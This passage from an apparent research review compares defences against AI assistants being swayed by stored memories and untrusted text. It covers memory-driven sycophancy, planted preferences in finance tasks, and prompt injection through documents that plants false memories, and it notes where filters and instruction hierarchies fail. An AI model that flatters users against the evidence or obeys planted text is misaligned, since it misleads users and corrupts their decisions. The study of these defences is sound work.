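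Neither of the two better remedies is ready for a product. Mem0 often combined the user's misconception and the assistant's correction into one confused belief, which it attributed to the user. A user told that antibiotics don't cure colds might be recorded as believing both that they do and that they don't. The summaries could not update old claims, so contradictions would build up over months of use. Bensal and colleagues suggest a version that saves both positions and records who held each.

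They also looked into filtering out harmful memories by training small classifiers to predict when adding a memory would turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Most scored below 70%, on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. It is apparently hard to tell from a memory's wording whether it will cause an error.

### Limiting what a memory can affect

Ning, Meng and colleagues (2026) found a likely reason in *MemAdapter*. They gave a model only memories that were true and relevant to the question, and its accuracy still fell from 96.0% to 77.3%. The percentages fit a test of only 75 questions, 14 of which the model no longer answered correctly. All 14 answers changed to follow the memory. A filter that removed false or unrelated memories would have let all of these memories through.

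MemAdapter therefore leaves the memories in place and limits what each one can affect. Suppose an assistant remembers that its user is a cardiologist, and she asks it to choose between two treatments. She prefers treatment A, but the patient's records support treatment B.

1. **Imagine other tasks.** The model considers requests in which the memory might come up. In an explanation of a new guideline, her profession justifies technical language. In a choice of treatment, it can't count as evidence about the patient.
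2. **Set limits for this request.** The model writes an instruction for each memory, such as that the user's profession may affect the wording but not the recommendation.
3. **Answer and check.** The model records which source supports each main part of its answer, then verifies that the memories stayed within their limits. The user sees only the answer.

Ning and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and five memory systems. The table shows results averaged over the systems. The first column of figures shows accuracy on MemSyco-Bench tasks in which the memory shouldn't decide the answer. The other columns show failure rates on PersistBench, the test built from items that models tend to fail.

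| Method | Correct when memory shouldn't decide | Sycophancy failures | Memories leaking into unrelated topics | Failures to use helpful memories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 58.1 | 79.5 | 34.3 | 2.6 |
| Anti-sycophancy instruction | 73.6 | 72.0 | 34.7 | 3.4 |
| Self-ReCheck (filters unnecessary memories) | 67.6 | 77.1 | 24.8 | 5.2 |
| MemGate (admits memories to suit the request) | 64.9 | 78.4 | 35.2 | 3.2 |
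| MemAdapter | 89.8 | 54.1 | 29.7 | 3.6 |

Self-ReCheck was best at keeping memories out of unrelated answers but barely reduced sycophancy. This makes sense if relevant memories cause most of the sycophancy. An assistant that no longer mentions the user's job when answering a question about GDP may still agree with her about her job when it shouldn't.

MemAdapter reduced sycophancy the most, but with every memory system, more than half of the PersistBench items still produced a sycophantic reply. It also sometimes made the model underuse stored information about the user. Failures to use a helpful memory increased with three of the five systems, most of all with LightMem, where they rose from 3% to 9%. With GPT-5.6 Sol, accuracy on tasks that called for personalisation fell by 4 to 9 points with three systems.

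How much MemAdapter outperformed the plain instruction depended on the memory system. On the MemSyco-Bench tasks in the table, the instruction scored within one percentage point of MemAdapter with A-MEM (90.8% against 91.2%) and NaiveRAG (89.8% against 90.8%). With LightMem, the instruction scored only 38.7%, compared with 88.8% for MemAdapter. A developer would need to test the simpler instruction on their own system before adopting MemAdapter.

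Much of the benefit may come from having the model think longer. As a control, Ning and colleagues gave the model three rounds of ordinary reflection, without imagined tasks. Across MemSyco-Bench, this raised average accuracy with NaiveRAG from 70.4% to 84.2%, compared with 89.9% for MemAdapter. The control therefore achieved about 70% of MemAdapter's improvement with the same number of model calls. Imagining other tasks reached 84.3% by itself. This step depends only on the memory and not on the current request, so an operator could in principle do it once, when saving the memory.

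### Filtering and scoring outside text

The memory remedies above assume that the memories came from the user. Text from strangers needs to be checked before it reaches the model or its memory. Zhao and colleagues tested three defences in their finance experiments, where background information about the user contradicted the correct answer. These defences could also be used against a planted description.

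One defence was a filter, a separate language model that removes biasing information from the prompt. Another gave the preference a reliability score of 0.05 out of 1 and the relevant financial information a score of 0.95. The table shows the percentage of FinanceBench questions answered correctly with the preference in the prompt.

| Model | No defence | Filter | Reliability scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
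| GPT-5 Nano | 47 | 65 | 46 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49 | 67 | 65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45 | 71 | 63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55 | 71 | 83 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | 61 | 47 |
| GLM-4.7 | 27 | 58 | 39 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27 | 60 | 42 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32 | 65 | 35 |

The filter raised average accuracy from 38% to 65%, recovering almost 60% of the accuracy lost to the preferences. On FinanceAgent it recovered about half, raising the average from 32% to 42%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the remaining loss partly to how technical the preferences were. Recognising that a formula for payment times is a bias and not part of the task requires knowledge of accounting.

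Filtering could be harder against a real attacker, who would try to make a planted description hard to detect. The researchers had asked the model that wrote the preferences to make them detectable, so that a system could flag and remove them. Zhao and colleagues also report the filter's results only for preferences in the user's prompt, but an outsider's text would more often arrive in a document or tool result.

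Reliability scores raised the average to 52.5%, mostly because of the larger proprietary models. They did not help GPT-5 Nano. But the paper describes the scored preferences as tool results, and models already averaged 51% when preferences appeared in tool results without a score. If that description is accurate, nearly all of the gain came from moving the text out of the user's message rather than from the scores. GPT-5.2 did worse with a score (65%) than with an ordinary tool result (79%).

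The researchers could also assign the right scores because they knew which text was misleading. A real system would have to score text by its source, for instance by trusting an audited filing more than an email. Scoring by source wouldn't identify a false preference already in memory, since that preference would have the same source label as the user's real ones.

The third defence was adversarial training. Zhao and colleagues trained GPT-OSS 20B on versions of financial questions with and without misleading preferences, using a sample of 1,000. Its accuracy rose from 36% to 38% when the preference was in the prompt, and fell from 32% to 31% when it was in a tool result. The model did acknowledge the preference in more of its wrong answers. This was a small experiment with one model and one mix of data, so it doesn't show that such training can't work.

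### Ranking and separating sources

A more general defence against prompt injection is an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of text in a prompt. A developer trains the model to follow the system message when a user's message conflicts with it, and to use documents and tool results as information without following instructions in them. If a résumé contains an instruction to rate the candidate highly, the model should ignore it.

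An instruction hierarchy settles conflicts between instructions, but some descriptions contain no instructions, such as "The applicant is an old friend of the bank's director." Even if a model gives the document containing this sentence the lowest priority, the sentence can still influence its decision, because the model is supposed to use information from the document.

The lender can create a conflict by adding a rule to the system prompt, such as "Decide only on income and debt payments." The hierarchy then determines which text should take priority. But to follow the rule, the model must ignore something it has read, and the instructions described earlier achieved that only some of the time. The finance results are consistent with this. Preferences usually did less harm in a tool result than in the user's message, as expected under a hierarchy, but they still cut average accuracy on FinanceBench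 by more than 30 points.

A hierarchy is more useful earlier, when an attacker is trying to plant the false memory. To do this through a document, the attacker must usually include an instruction to save the memory. A model that refuses instructions from documents would not save it. If the false memory is saved anyway, ranking sources may make matters worse, because the planted sentence is now stored with facts that the assistant attributes to the user.

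Software can also keep trusted and untrusted text apart. The lender could have one model read the application and fill in a form with three numbers: take-home pay, current debt payments and the cost of the new loan. An ordinary program would then check whether the two debt figures together exceed 36% of take-home pay. The form has no field for a friendship with the director, so the sentence can't reach the decision.

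This protection is much stronger than a learned ranking, but it works only if the task fits a form. A recruiter who wants an overall view of a candidate can't reduce a résumé to three numbers. The model that fills in the form also still reads the untrusted text. If a document claims that the applicant's bank counts bonuses as regular pay, the model may enter the wrong income, and the program will make the wrong decision even though it works as designed.

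A developer can also limit what a model can do after it reads untrusted text. An assistant summarising a stranger's web page doesn't need to write to memory or send money, so software can block both. A description on the page may still bias the summary, but the bias won't last into later conversations.

### Comparison of the defences

| Defence | Error it addresses | Evidence | Cost or weakness |
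| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objectivity instruction | Lost accuracy after an irrelevant user description | Relative change on SimpleQA fell from 89% to 58% for Sonnet 3 and from 22% to 0.3% for Sonnet 3.5 | Almost free, but a similar instruction increased bias in 5 of 12 tests |
| Answering first, then revising in the role | Effects of irrelevant details in an assigned role | Improved robustness only in the two largest of nine models | An extra call, and the role has less effect where it should matter |
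| Identity-robust generation | Differences between identities | Bias fell by 57% to 89%, usually by about a point or less | Extra calls, missed implicit cues and some wrong decisions about relevance |
| Blinded copy | Influence of a known fact on a decision | The copy can't react to text it doesn't receive | An extra call, and someone must choose what to hide |
| Prose summaries as memory | Misconceptions saved without their corrections | Sycophancy on moral dilemmas fell from 41% to 13%, with recall up 2 points | No way to update old claims, and tested only against Mem0 |
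| MemAdapter | Memories that affect more than they should | PersistBench sycophancy failures fell from about 80% to 54% | Three stages of model calls, and sometimes less use of helpful memories |
| Language model filter | Preferences that contradict the evidence | Recovered 50% to 60% of the lost accuracy in finance | An extra call, and tested on preferences written to be detectable |
| Reliability scores | Misleading text from weak sources | Accuracy on FinanceBench rose from 38% to 52.5%, perhaps because of where the text appeared | Someone must know which sources are weak |
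| Adversarial training | Preferences that contradict the evidence | Accuracy rose from 36% to 38% in one small model | Access to the weights and training data |
| Instruction hierarchy | Planted commands, including orders to save a memory | Preferences did less harm in tool results for seven of eight models, though this didn't test a hierarchy directly | Gives the model nothing to refuse in a plain description |
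| Separating untrusted text | Planted text that reaches a decision or a tool | Software enforces the limit | Works only for tasks that fit fixed fields or need few permissions |
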